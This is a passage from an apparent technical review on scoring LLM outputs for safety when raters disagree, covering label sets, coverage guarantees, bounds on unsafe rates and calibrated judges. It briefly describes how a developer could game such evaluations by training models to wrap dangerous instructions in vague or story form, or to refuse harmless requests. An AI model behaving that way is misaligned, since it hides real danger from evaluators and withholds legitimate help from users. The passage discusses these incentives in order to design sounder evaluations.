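| Pooled set with group coverages | The set contains the answer of a random member of the whole pool at least 90% of the time | {safe}, with coverage of 95% for A and 70% for B |

Keeping a separate set for each group preserves the most information, but whoever uses the data must decide which set to act on. Taking the union of the groups' sets avoids that decision and retains every listed group's labels. The union may still exclude some ratings on a severity scale, but with only two labels it often becomes {safe, unsafe}, which excludes neither.

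The union's guarantee also applies to only one group at a time. The probability that the union contains both a random A member's answer and a random B member's answer could be as low as 80%. With ten groups, the probability that it contains one random member's answer from every group could be zero. To guarantee that this happens at least 90% of the time, the team would have to set a 99% target for each group, which needs at least 99 rated items per group.

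The pooled record requires the fewest resources and usually has smaller sets than the union. Its coverage for each group is measured rather than guaranteed, and measuring it requires test items that the team didn't use for calibration. If the sets contain group B's answer on 70 of 100 test items, B's true coverage could plausibly be from about 61% to 79%. That range is narrow enough to show readers a serious shortfall, but reporting the shortfall doesn't make the sets include B's answers more often.

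### Does equal coverage treat groups fairly?

Equal coverage is appealing because, without it, the pipeline is wrong about some groups more often than others, usually those with the fewest votes. Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant, in *There are no solutions, only trade-offs*, found that existing ways of combining safety ratings erase differences between intersectional groups.

The objection is that a group cares about how informative its sets are, as well as their coverage. If the judge and the score stay the same, the only way to raise group B's coverage is to add labels to its sets, which makes them less informative. *FedCF* (2025) reports that, under several definitions of fairness, stricter requirements also produce larger sets on average.

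In *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects decisions. They recruited 200 people for each of three classification tasks and gave each person 50 items. A quarter of the participants worked unaided. The others saw label sets with a target coverage of 90%, made with one threshold, with a separate threshold for each group, or with a method that fixes the average set size. The groups here were defined by the people in the items, such as older people in photographs.

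Each cell gives the figure for one threshold, then the figure for separate thresholds. The last column shows the largest improvement in any group's odds of a correct answer divided by the smallest, so 1 means all groups benefited equally.

| Task | Largest coverage gap | Largest gap in average set size | Inequality of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in photographs, by age | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 labels | 1.26 → 1.51 |
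| Occupations in biographies, by gender | 2.7 → 0.0 points | 0.03 → 0.43 labels | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Emotions in speech, by gender | 3.9 → 0.6 points | 0.07 → 0.71 labels | 1.01 → 1.28 |

Separate thresholds made coverage more equal but benefits less equal in all three tasks. For photographs of older people, participants' odds of a correct answer, compared with answering unaided, were 8% higher with one threshold and 9% lower with separate thresholds, though neither difference was statistically significant. Cresswell and colleagues treat the inequality ratio as a descriptive statistic, so the main evidence is that all three tasks showed the same pattern.

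They recommend equal set sizes instead, but the biographies task in their own data is an exception. There, the method with a fixed average size produced almost identical set sizes for men and women, yet its inequality ratio was 1.34, as high as with separate thresholds. Equal sizes would also not correct group B's 70% coverage.

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on more datasets with an LLM in place of the human participants. They again found that equal set sizes were associated with fairer outcomes and that equal coverage often made outcomes less fair. The two teams share members, so this isn't independent confirmation. Liu and colleagues favor sorting labels into clusters of similar difficulty and giving each cluster a threshold that all groups share. This avoids splitting the calibration data by group but doesn't guarantee coverage for any group.

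These findings carry over only partly to groups of raters, because the participants were looking for one correct answer, while a safety reviewer with sets for groups A and B is looking at two groups' opinions. If B's set is nearly always {safe, unsafe}, she learns little about B's view and may follow A's narrower set, which would harm B in much the same way. But if the pipeline sends a reply to review whenever any group's set contains "unsafe", people will check more of the replies B objects to because B's sets are larger. A team should therefore publish average set size next to coverage for each group. Before it adopts separate thresholds, it should also test how they change its reviewers' decisions.

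### Who chooses the groups?

All of these guarantees apply only to the groups on the team's list. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tilted Mondrian*, point out that equal coverage between groups can hide large gaps within them. Suppose a fifth of replies concern race, and the sets cover group B's answers on 60% of those and 97.5% of the rest. B's coverage is

0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.975 = 0.90,

so the report shows no problem, although the sets fail B on the topic where its judgement may matter most. Gao and colleagues propose adjusting the scores within such categories to narrow the gaps while keeping each group's overall guarantee. They also derive a limit on how far any method can narrow them when the groups' overall coverage is equal.

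Movva and colleagues suggest that country of origin or past experience of online harm could matter more than race and gender. A team could search its data for the groups with the worst coverage, but some groups will show low coverage by chance. If it tests 71 groups at the 5% level and no real differences exist, it should still expect three or four to fail. The team should either choose its groups before calibration or use new ratings to check any low coverage it finds.

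Choosing which groups to protect is a value judgment, as is choosing the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that weighting by population, weighting groups equally and protecting the worst-off group express different moral priorities. Black raters have a claim to be heard on a joke about lynching, whatever their share of the pool. When the question is whether a reply breaks a written policy, group ratings are more useful for checking whether the policy overlooks some harms. Whoever makes these choices should publish the groups, the reason for including each, and the number of people who represented it.

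## How is a model scored when some labels are sets?

Most safety evaluations produce an unsafe rate, but an output labeled {safe, unsafe} can't be counted as either safe or unsafe. A team can still calculate a range for the rate from the label sets and their coverage.

### From label sets to a range

Let L be the share of a model's outputs labeled {unsafe}, and let U be the share labeled either {unsafe} or {safe, unsafe}. The label set omits the reference label for at most a share α of outputs.

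Every truly unsafe output either has "unsafe" in its set or is a miss, so the true rate is at most U + α. Every output with the set {unsafe} is truly unsafe unless it is a miss, so the true rate is at least L − α. Together,

L − α ≤ true unsafe rate ≤ U + α.

Suppose a team has 1,000 outputs and α is 0.05, which allows 50 misses:

| Label set | Outputs | Fewest that could be unsafe | Most that could be unsafe |
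|---|---|---|---|
| {safe} | 700 | 0 | 50 |
| {unsafe} | 120 | 70 | 120 |
| {safe, unsafe} | 180 | 0 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 | 350 |

With L at 12%, U at 30% and 50 misses, the true rate is between 7% and 35%. It is 7% if all 50 misses have the set {unsafe} and every two-label output is safe. It is 35% if all 50 misses have the set {safe} and every two-label output is unsafe.

The same method works on a severity scale where 1 or higher is unsafe. A set such as {1, 2} counts toward both L and U, while the tea reply's {0, 1} counts only toward U.

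The range is (U − L) + 2α wide, which here is 18 + 10 = 28 points. Raising the coverage target from 95% to 99% would cut the 2α term by 8 points, but the whole range would narrow only if the higher target added a second label to fewer than 80 of the outputs.

When harm is rare, α dominates the result. If only 2% of sets contain "unsafe", the upper bound is still 7%. Label-conditional coverage gives a much better bound. If the sets include "unsafe" for at least 95% of truly unsafe outputs, then U is at least 0.95 times the true rate, so the true rate is at most

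0.02 / 0.95 = 2.1%.

In the main example, label-conditional coverage of 95% for both labels would narrow the range only slightly, to between 7.4% and 31.6%.

### What more data can't fix

These bounds treat L and U as exact. If the 1,000 outputs are a random sample of what the model produces, L has a margin of error of about 2 points and U about 3, which widens the range to roughly 5% to 38%. The miss rate also varies with the calibration set. With 1,000 calibration items and a 95% target, its standard deviation is 0.7 points around 5%. A cautious team might therefore assume a miss rate of 6% instead of 5%, which widens the range to about 4% to 39%.

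A larger sample would remove most of this added width, but even a million outputs would leave the original range of 7% to 35%. Statisticians call this partial identification, which means that the data and assumptions limit a quantity to a range that more data of the same kind can't reduce to a single value. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) applies the idea to LLM judges and builds on work that the economist Charles Manski and others published in the 1990s.

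Chen and colleagues prove that without outside evidence about the judges' errors, any unsafe rate from 0% to 100% is compatible with the judges' votes. This holds for any number of judges, even if they all agree, because their answers could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that unsafe outputs get at least as many "unsafe" votes on average as safe ones doesn't narrow the range, since the averages could still be equal. A measured lower limit on how often a judge is right about each label does narrow it. The formulas that Chen and colleagues derive from such limits also give the 7.4% and 31.6% above.

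Chen and colleagues illustrate this with 1,000 responses, of which experts rated 65% toxic and GPT-4 flagged 56.2%. By a cautious estimate, GPT-4 recognized at least 75.5% of toxic responses and passed at least 82.3% of the others, which puts the toxic rate between 46.8% and 74.4%. With only the number of "toxic" votes from GPT-4 and two weaker LLMs, the range would be 30.8% to 78.8%, because the count doesn't show which model cast each vote. A team should therefore store every judge's answer along with the label set. The example is somewhat optimistic, since they measured the judges' accuracy and the flagged shares on the same responses. But the judges are old, and better ones would give narrower ranges.

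### Does α hold for this model?

Teams often calibrate on outputs from several models. If one model supplies a quarter of the outputs and the pool has a 5% miss rate, that model's own miss rate could be as high as 20%. Its range in the example would then be 0% to 50%.

Judges' errors do seem to vary this much. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web agents' runs with expert labels. Three LLM judges recognized 84% to 88% of successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues didn't rerun the analysis, and they note that something other than length may have caused the drop. The labels are for success rather than safety, but the same arithmetic applies.

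Suppose a judge recognizes 80% of unsafe outputs in a pool and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The usual correction subtracts 0.05 from the flagged share and divides by 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. Now suppose that one agent has longer runs, so the judge recognizes only 40% of its unsafe outputs. If its true unsafe rate is 20%, the judge flags

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 12%,

and the correction turns this into 9.3%, less than half the true rate.

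In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that this correction was off by as much as 24.5 points for one agent and never put the four in the correct order in 250 runs. The safest course is to calibrate on outputs from the model under evaluation, or at least to measure coverage on a random sample of them.

### Can we still rank models?

Suppose model X has the label sets in the table above and model Y has 770 {safe}, 60 {unsafe} and 170 {safe, unsafe}. X's range is 7% to 35% and Y's is 1% to 28%. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from these bounds which model is safer.

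The midpoints, 21% and 14.5%, don't show which of X and Y is safer, because nothing makes the midpoint more likely than any other value in the range. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues shifted the centers of agents' intervals alternately up and down by 2.5 points, and ranking by midpoint never recovered the true order in 1,000 runs. They propose reporting a set of possible ranks instead. If a third model had a range of 40% to 60%, it would certainly be the least safe, while X and Y could each be first or second.

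Testing both models on the same prompts reduces sampling error, because neither can get easier prompts than the other. It doesn't by itself narrow the range that comes from the set-valued labels. X's unsafe rate could still be anywhere from 21 points below Y's to 34 points above it.

The range narrows if some ambiguous outputs must have the same true label. Suppose that on 150 prompts, both models politely deflect an offensive remark, and the policy doesn't specify whether deflection is safe. Any consistent ruling would treat both replies alike, so these 150 pairs cancel out, leaving X with 30 ambiguous outputs and Y with 20. Since X also has 60 more {unsafe} outputs, its unsafe rate would be 4 to 9 points higher if no set were a miss. With up to 50 misses per model, the difference could be from −6 to 19 points, so either model could have the higher rate. If an audit showed that each model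 had no more than 10 misses, the difference would be 2 to 11 points, and X would be less safe on these prompts.

A model's results on prompts from one template tend to rise and fall together, so these prompts need extra care. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems on 400 tasks from 40 software repositories. An analysis that treated the tasks as independent found at least one false difference between systems in 18.8% of runs. Grouping the tasks by repository reduced this to 3.5%. Treating fifty variants of one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) as independent could similarly create false differences in a safety ranking.

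### How ignoring ambiguous outputs rewards vagueness

Some evaluations leave out items without a clear label. In *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, six specialists classified tissue samples, and the accuracy figures for each diagnosis excluded cases where they split three to three. The paper gives a sensible reason, which is that these cases had no majority and the truth remained unclear. Scores on such cases may also mean little, because an expert may do no better than someone who labels at random when the correct answers are very uncertain, as *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues.

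But in a safety evaluation, the same rule would give developers a bad incentive. Model X has 820 outputs with a single label, 120 of them {unsafe}, so its unsafe rate under the rule is 14.6%. Suppose the developer trains the model to hint at dangerous instructions or wrap them in a story, and 100 of the clear violations become ambiguous. The rate falls to

20 / 720 = 2.8%,

although the model may be just as dangerous. Counting ambiguous outputs as safe has a similar flaw, since the rate would fall from 12% to 2%. The upper bound U + α stays at 35% because the changed outputs still have "unsafe" in their sets.

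A developer who runs the evaluation could also turn some {unsafe} sets into {safe, unsafe} without changing the model, by using a weaker judge or a higher coverage target. An outside evaluator should therefore fix the judge, the prompts and α before testing, and publish the number of outputs with each label set so that anyone can calculate the rate under a different rule.

If the upper bound is the score, a developer could lower it by making the model refuse harmless requests that sound risky, so the evaluation should measure unnecessary refusals too. The upper bound also penalizes a model for gaps in the policy. Whether a single ambiguous output should delay a release is a separate decision.

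### Correcting a judge's average with human labels

A team that needs only the total doesn't have to build a set for each output. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small labeled sample with predictions for a large unlabeled one, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. In this setting, the predictions come from an LLM judge and the labels from people:

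estimated rate = judge's rate on all outputs + average of (human label − judge's label) on the sample,

where "unsafe" counts as 1 and "safe" as 0.

Suppose the judge must give each of the 1,000 outputs a single label and calls 200 of them unsafe. A panel labels a random 200 of the 1,000. It finds 14 unsafe outputs that the judge had passed and 6 safe ones that the judge had flagged. The estimate is

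0.20 + (14 − 6) / 200 = 24%,

with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 29%. The panel's 200 labels alone would give about 18% to 30%. Even with a judge that agrees with the panel 90% of the time, most of the precision comes from the human labels.

A poor judge can make the estimate less precise. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.3% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot replies. If each of the two possible answers is right about half the time and unlabeled data are plentiful, PPI with such a judge gives an interval about 13% wider than human labels alone would give. An extension called PPI++ adjusts the weight on the judge's predictions, which would make the interval about 7% narrower than with human labels alone. The paper instead proposes using the judge only on comparisons where a classifier predicts it will agree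 with people.

With PPI, the team measures the judge's errors on a random sample from the model it is scoring, so those errors don't have to be the same for every model. In the four-agent benchmark from Ameur and colleagues, the usual correction was off by as much as 24.5 points, while random human audits kept the average error below 0.3 points for every agent. The 95% intervals contained the true rate about 94% of the time. Most of this evidence is simulated, but the lack of bias follows from the random selection, so it should carry over to real evaluations with valid human labels.

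Label sets can help the team choose which outputs to send to the panel. The team could send half of the two-label outputs and a tenth of the others, then weight each of the panel's labels by the inverse of its selection probability, so that labels from the second group count ten times. As with anchor sets, outputs with one label also need some chance of selection. The benefit may be small, since the average error fell only from 2.3 to 2.1 points when Ameur and colleagues audited uncertain cases more often.

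Teams should also decide in advance when to stop labeling. In 200 simulated audits, Ameur and colleagues recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. All of an audit's intervals contained the true value in only 53.5% of the audits, so a team that stops as soon as the interval looks good may stop on one that misses the true value. With their method for continuous monitoring, every interval contained the true value in 99.5% of the audits, but the intervals were wider.

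PPI treats the human label as the truth, so the choice of reference label still matters. If 40% of raters would call each of a model's outputs unsafe, the unsafe rate is 40% when the reference is one randomly chosen rater per output, but zero when it is the majority vote of a large panel. PPI also reproduces any mistake the raters share.

### Giving partial credit for disputed outputs

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) uses only the raters' answers. It estimates each rater's error profile almost as the Dawid-Skene model does, but keeps the resulting probabilities instead of choosing the most likely label. Each item's score is its posterior expected credit. For an unsafe rate, a reply with a 61% probability of being unsafe would count as 0.61 of an unsafe reply, and the model's rate would be the average over all replies.

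Bonagiri and colleagues mainly want a ranking that changes little when a different subset of raters rates the responses. They tested this on four datasets of human ratings. In MT-Bench, 65 people had rated 960 responses from six chatbots and were unanimous on only 16.6% of them. Across random subsets of these raters, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.259 under majority vote and 0.197 under STABLEVAL. With all the raters, both methods ranked the six chatbots in the same order.

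The other datasets give little support for the method. Two of them, including the only one about abusive language, covered just two systems, which every method always ranked in the same order. In the last dataset, two experts rated 39 medical summaries, and STABLEVAL was less stable than majority vote (0.587 against 0.503).

Bonagiri and colleagues also ran simulations with known true scores and say that STABLEVAL consistently had lower error than majority vote. Their own results show exceptions. The table gives the mean squared error of the systems' scores, multiplied by 1,000:

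| Simulation | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene, most likely label | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three ratings per item | 4.78 | 3.59 | 5.71 |
| Nine ratings per item | 1.09 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| No adversarial raters | 2.02 | 1.38 | 2.05 |
| 40% adversarial raters | 8.42 | 3.47 | 5.54 |

STABLEVAL did worst with three ratings per item, a common panel size in safety work. Choosing the most likely label was more accurate in every simulation. Partial credit is a sensible way to avoid sudden jumps when one vote changes the majority, but these results don't show that it makes a model's score more accurate.

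The method assumes that a true level exists and that, given that level, raters err independently. Raters who share a mistake can therefore produce a stable but wrong ranking. The reported confidence intervals are also too narrow, because Bonagiri and colleagues resample the items but keep each item's credit fixed, which leaves out uncertainty about the raters' error profiles. For 1,000 outputs and a rate near 24%, such an interval would be about 5 percentage points wide at most, even if the profiles were badly wrong.

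### Accuracy when the majority is uncertain

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) scores a classifier rather than the model whose outputs the classifier labels. Its measure could help a safety team test an LLM judge against a small human panel.

A three-to-two vote for "unsafe" doesn't prove that most people would call a reply unsafe. Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy takes this into account in three steps:

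1. Use a statistical model to draw many label distributions that could plausibly have produced the raters' answers.
2. Find the most common label in each distribution.
3. Give the classifier credit equal to the share of draws in which its answer contains that label.

In the simpler of their two statistical models, a number γ represents how much the team trusts the raters. If γ is 5 for the three-to-two vote, "unsafe" is the most common label in about 69% of draws. A judge that answers "unsafe" gets 0.69 of a point, and one that answers "safe" gets 0.31. If γ is 50, they get about 0.92 and 0.08. With unlimited trust, the measure equals ordinary accuracy.

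Stutz and colleagues applied it to classifiers that list the three most likely skin conditions in a photograph. The top condition was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. At a medium level of trust, accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the best and worst draws. Ordinary accuracy was usually too high. Requiring a classifier's whole list to match the raters' most plausible conditions changed the ranking of the four classifiers.

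The credit also depends on the statistical model. For one photograph, the same list of conditions got a credit of 0.70 under one model and 0.52 under the other. Stutz and colleagues don't claim to know the right level of trust, so they report results for a range of levels.

The reference label here is the most common label in the raters' true distribution. If 60% of a very large panel calls a reply unsafe, the most common label is certain and the adjustment disappears, even though 40% disagree. The measure therefore reflects uncertainty about which label is most common, and it can hide a large disagreement that has been measured precisely.

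### Which method gives the tightest range?

The methods compare as follows on the 1,000 outputs in the running example. The figure for label sets includes the allowances for sampling and calibration.

| Method | Label that counts as true | What must hold | Range for the unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label sets | The reference label used in calibration | The miss rate α holds for this model | About 4% to 39% |
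| PPI | The panel's label | The panel labels a random sample of this model's outputs | About 19% to 29% |
| STABLEVAL | A hidden level behind the ratings | Raters err independently, and the model estimates their errors well | At most about 5 points wide |
| Uncertainty-adjusted accuracy | The top label in the raters' unknown distribution | The statistical model and the level of trust are right | None, because it scores the judge |

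STABLEVAL's range is the narrowest, but only because it leaves out the errors most likely to matter. PPI gives the narrowest range that is defensible without assuming anything about how the judge errs. That range also keeps narrowing with more human labels, while the bounds from label sets eventually stop.

A team that calibrates on a random sample of the model's own outputs already has the human labels that PPI needs. The average of 1,000 such labels would estimate a 24% unsafe rate to within about 3 points, without a judge or label sets.

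## When is a distribution, an abstention or a further rating better than a set?

A team can often measure a model's unsafe rate without label sets, but it may still need a record for each output, for example to decide whether to block it. That record could be an abstention, meaning the judge gave no verdict, or a label distribution instead of a set. The team could also try to remove the doubt by collecting more ratings or clarifying the policy.

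### When a set and an abstention are equivalent

With only two labels, a pipeline that records sets can record only {safe}, {unsafe} or {safe, unsafe}. These are equivalent to the answers of a judge that can say safe, say unsafe or abstain. The set {safe, unsafe} rules out neither label, so a reader learns only that the pipeline failed to produce a single label.

Sets are more informative when there are more labels. On the severity scale from 0 to 3, the reply about tea had the set {0, 1}, the reply about cleaning products had {2, 3}, and the story about a weapon might deserve {0, 3}. A judge that abstained on all three would leave the same record for each. With the sets, a team could block the cleaning products reply without settling its exact severity, since 2 and 3 are both unsafe, and have a senior reviewer look at the weapon story before the tea reply.

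If a reply's policy categories are given as the set {harassment, hate speech}, a reader knows that the reply breaks the policy but can't tell whether the set means "one of these" or "both". A threat against someone because of their religion, for example, can break both rules. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each category avoids the problem, provided that raters answer each question independently. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) found that human raters often filed a conversation under one category and overlooked another that also applied.

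### Judges that answer only when confident

Abstentions can come with a guarantee too. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, let an LLM judge answer only when its confidence reaches a threshold. They choose the threshold so that

P(the answer matches the human majority, given that the judge answers) ≥ 1 − α.

This guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration items. The search for the threshold starts with a very strict one and lowers it step by step. Each step counts the judge's disagreements with people on the calibration items the judge would answer, then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. The search stops at the last threshold before this limit exceeds α.

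Suppose α and δ are both 0.1, and at some threshold the judge answers 200 calibration items and disagrees with people on 12. The upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 8.8%, so the threshold passes. With 16 disagreements, the limit would be about 11% and the threshold would fail, even though the observed rate is only 8%.

Jung and colleagues tested this on pairs of responses, asking the judge to predict which one people preferred. A cheap model answered first and passed the pair to a stronger one when it wasn't confident enough. On a set of chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, the judges answered 63.2% of the pairs and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 Turbo, answering every pair, agreed with people about 78% of the time. Letting it answer only when its own confidence was at least 85% met the target in just 0.1% of splits, so a judge's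 stated confidence is a poor substitute for calibration. These models are old, but the guarantee doesn't depend on which model is the judge, and a better judge would answer more often.

A selective judge's guarantee limits the error rate among the replies it answers, while coverage limits the error rate across all replies. Suppose label sets have 90% coverage on 1,000 replies, and 600 replies get one label while 400 get {safe, unsafe}. The two-label sets always contain the correct label, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the 600 single labels, making up to 16.7% of them wrong. A selective judge with a 90% guarantee that answered the same 600 replies would be wrong on about 60 at most. Selective judging is therefore the better choice when nobody will check the single labels.

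The guarantee doesn't cover the 400 replies without an answer. Like marginal coverage, it can hold even if the judge misses every unsafe reply, as long as such replies are rare. An abstention is only weak evidence that people disagree. On average, 81.5% of human raters chose the majority answer on pairs the judges left unanswered, compared with 90.2% on pairs they answered.

### What a distribution adds

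Suppose raters split 51 to 49 on one reply and 90 to 10 on another, with "safe" ahead both times. If a set includes every label chosen by at least 8% of raters, both replies get {safe, unsafe}. A team can compute the sets later from stored distributions, but it can't recover the distributions from the sets.

The difference matters when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose missing an unsafe reply costs four times as much as blocking a safe one, and the reference label is a randomly chosen rater's answer. Blocking then has the lower expected cost when the probability of "unsafe" is above

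1 / (1 + 4) = 20%,

so the team should block the first reply and allow the second.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a set doesn't show which of its members are more credible. There is therefore no single best way to use it to get the best average result. To limit the worst case, a decision maker should choose the action whose worst outcome, over all the labels in the set, is least bad. In the example, that means blocking both replies. This rule may be right for instructions on making explosives, but in ordinary conversation it would block a lot of harmless text.

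A distribution is better than a set only if its probabilities are roughly right. Sets keep their coverage even when a judge's scores are poor, because they grow to compensate, but errors in a distribution lead directly to wrong decisions. Hullman and colleagues note that full calibration is also difficult with many labels, since the data it needs grows exponentially with the number of labels.

### How majority labels distort confidence

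A judge's confidence is calibrated if, for example, its top label is correct on 80% of the replies where it gives that label 80% confidence. As with voted and aggregated coverage, "correct" can mean matching the majority or matching one randomly chosen rater. If raters split 60 to 40 on a reply, a judge that always predicts the majority label should have 100% confidence by the first standard and 60% by the second.

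Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, studied what happens when a team calibrates by the first standard and users rely on the second. They mainly used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number T before converting them into probabilities. For raw scores of 2 and 0, the top label gets 88% when T is 1 and 73% when T is 2. Fitting T to majority labels tends to make it too low, because high confidence is rewarded even on items that divide the raters.

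They first showed this on artificial data with three clusters of points. Raters agreed on two clusters and split 70 to 30 on the third. Calibrating on majority labels reduced the average gap between confidence and correctness from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points when majority labels counted as correct, but raised it from 6.3 to 9.6 points when individual raters' answers did. A team that checked only against majority labels would think calibration had helped.

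They then tested two classifiers on each of CIFAR-10H, ChaosNLI and two collections of skin images. Each skin image had nine or five simulated raters. The table shows the gap against individual raters' answers, in percentage points, for one model per dataset.

| Dataset | No calibration | Majority labels | Full vote shares | One random rating per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (photographs) | 5.0 | 4.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
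| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 27.8 | 10.6 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| ISIC 2019 (skin images) | 25.9 | 18.7 | 9.8 | 10.1 |
| DermaMNIST (skin images) | 34.6 | 22.3 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

A more flexible calibration method that used majority labels did worse than temperature scaling in seven of the eight tests, so the problem is the labels rather than the method. One random rating per item worked about as well as the full vote shares, differing by at most 0.4 points in any test. As with aggregated coverage, a team that assigns raters at random therefore doesn't need a panel for each item.

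For teams that have only majority labels, Tao and colleagues also tried estimating the raters' disagreement from the model's own uncertainty. This reduced the gap by 77% in the best case and 9% in the worst. This method can't work well when the judge is confident about replies that people disagree about.

These gaps are averages, so they can hide large errors on single items. On ChaosNLI, calibration with majority labels left an average gap of about 11 points, but for individual items the model's confidence differed from the raters' vote share by 19 to 25 points on average. A judge's distribution is therefore more trustworthy for a large group of replies than for one reply, where the team may need more human ratings. The simulated raters are a poor test of these single-item errors because their disagreement depended only on the diagnosis and not on the image, and none of the datasets concerns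 safety.

### How many raters does one item need?

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) simulated ways to divide a rating budget between more items and more raters per item. They based the simulations on real ratings of toxicity, offensiveness and chatbot safety, including those in the DICES dataset. They varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, then checked which combinations could reliably detect a difference between two models.

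The usual one to five raters per item were often too few, and reliable results often needed more than 10. The best split between items and raters per item depended on the measure. Adding items helped more than adding raters when comparing models with the majority vote, but capturing the range of opinion required more raters per item. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if split well, though even more ratings could give unreliable results if split badly.

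One rating per item is enough to check calibration, but measuring disagreement about an item takes several. A team that can collect 1,000 ratings could get one on each of 1,000 replies to learn whether the judge is overconfident on average, or twenty on each of 50 replies to learn how far people disagree about those 50.

Further ratings help most when the doubt comes from a small panel. If 80% of possible raters would call a reply unsafe, a panel of three will reach the same majority verdict 90% of the time, and a panel of 11 will reach it 99% of the time. If only 60% would, the eight extra ratings raise the figure from 65% to just 75%. When raters are this divided, the team should record the split, though so few raters give only a rough estimate of it.

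### When should a team reduce disagreement instead?

More ratings won't clarify an unclear rule. Berlin and Swanda at Cisco argue that when two models read the same short definition and disagree, the definition is incomplete. To fix this, they use a long document for each category, with decision rules, exceptions and worked examples. The harassment document has over 300 lines. An LLM drafts the text, people decide the disputed points, and disagreements between models show where the document needs revising.

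They tested the documents on 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and on samples from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows how many conversations per 1,000 led to disagreement about whether the user intended harm. The HarmBench columns count conversations on which three raters weren't unanimous, and the WildChat columns count those on which GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed.

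| Category | HarmBench, three people, long definition | HarmBench, three LLMs, long definition | WildChat, short definition | WildChat, long definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 38 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Non-violent crime | 301 | 84 | 10.1 | 1.6 |
| Hate speech | 23 | 14 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

The HarmBench columns compare people with LLMs rather than short definitions with long ones, and people who had the full document still split on 30% of the conversations about non-violent crime. The study therefore doesn't show that long definitions make human raters consistent, but it does show that the choice of definition matters. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4's labels differed between definitions on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 HarmBench conversations.

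The improvement on WildChat was large, with disagreement between one pair of models falling by a factor of 57. Part of this may come from the long definitions excluding many cases, such as harassment of fictional characters. Two models that label almost everything harmless will rarely disagree, and one sample had only 16 positive cases of harassment under the long definition. Consistency among LLMs also doesn't prove they are accurate, since they can share mistakes.

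Even with the long definitions, three leading models disagreed 191 times on WildChat. In a sample that Berlin and Swanda checked by hand, most of these disagreements were truly ambiguous cases. The models cited different provisions of the same document, for example a rule about slurs and an exception for educational material. Until someone decides which provision takes priority, a set with both labels is a fair record.

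A team should clarify the policy when the same question keeps coming up and someone has the authority to decide it. For example, a ruling on polite deflection would settle how to label every such reply, while label sets would only mark each one as disputed. A definition of offensiveness can't replace people's reactions, so the team should keep the answers people gave.

### Do sets help people make decisions?

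When a reviewer makes the final decision, a record is useful only if it helps her decide. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people. Each participant identified objects in briefly shown photographs, emotions in online comments, or types of names in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw a model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw conformal sets with about the same coverage as the three-label lists.

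People with conformal sets were more accurate than people with fixed lists in all three tasks, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. They were more accurate than people with no help by 0.8 to 1.0 standard deviations. On the emotions task, accuracy was 59.1% with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The sets didn't consistently make people faster.

This is good evidence that sets of varying size beat fixed lists, but it is weaker evidence for recording doubt as a set. The benefit was largest when the set had only one label, and so was the same as an ordinary label. In two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was more accurate than people who had the sets. No group saw the model's probabilities, so the trial can't show whether a distribution would have worked better.

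A set's usefulness also depends on whether people may choose a label outside it. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people who sorted noisy images into 16 categories. Some had to choose from the set, while others could also pick "Other" and name a different label. People were more accurate when restricted to the set, across the whole range of competitive coverage targets. People working without help were right 76.0% of the time and the classifier 84.8%, so overruling the classifier was probably a mistake more often than not.

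Restricting a person to the labels in a set can make her wrong when she would have been right alone, because the set may exclude her answer. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. If sets miss the true label for 5% of items, and she would have recognised it in two-fifths of those cases, the restriction makes her wrong on 2% of all items. In their experiments, the sets that gave the highest average accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%.

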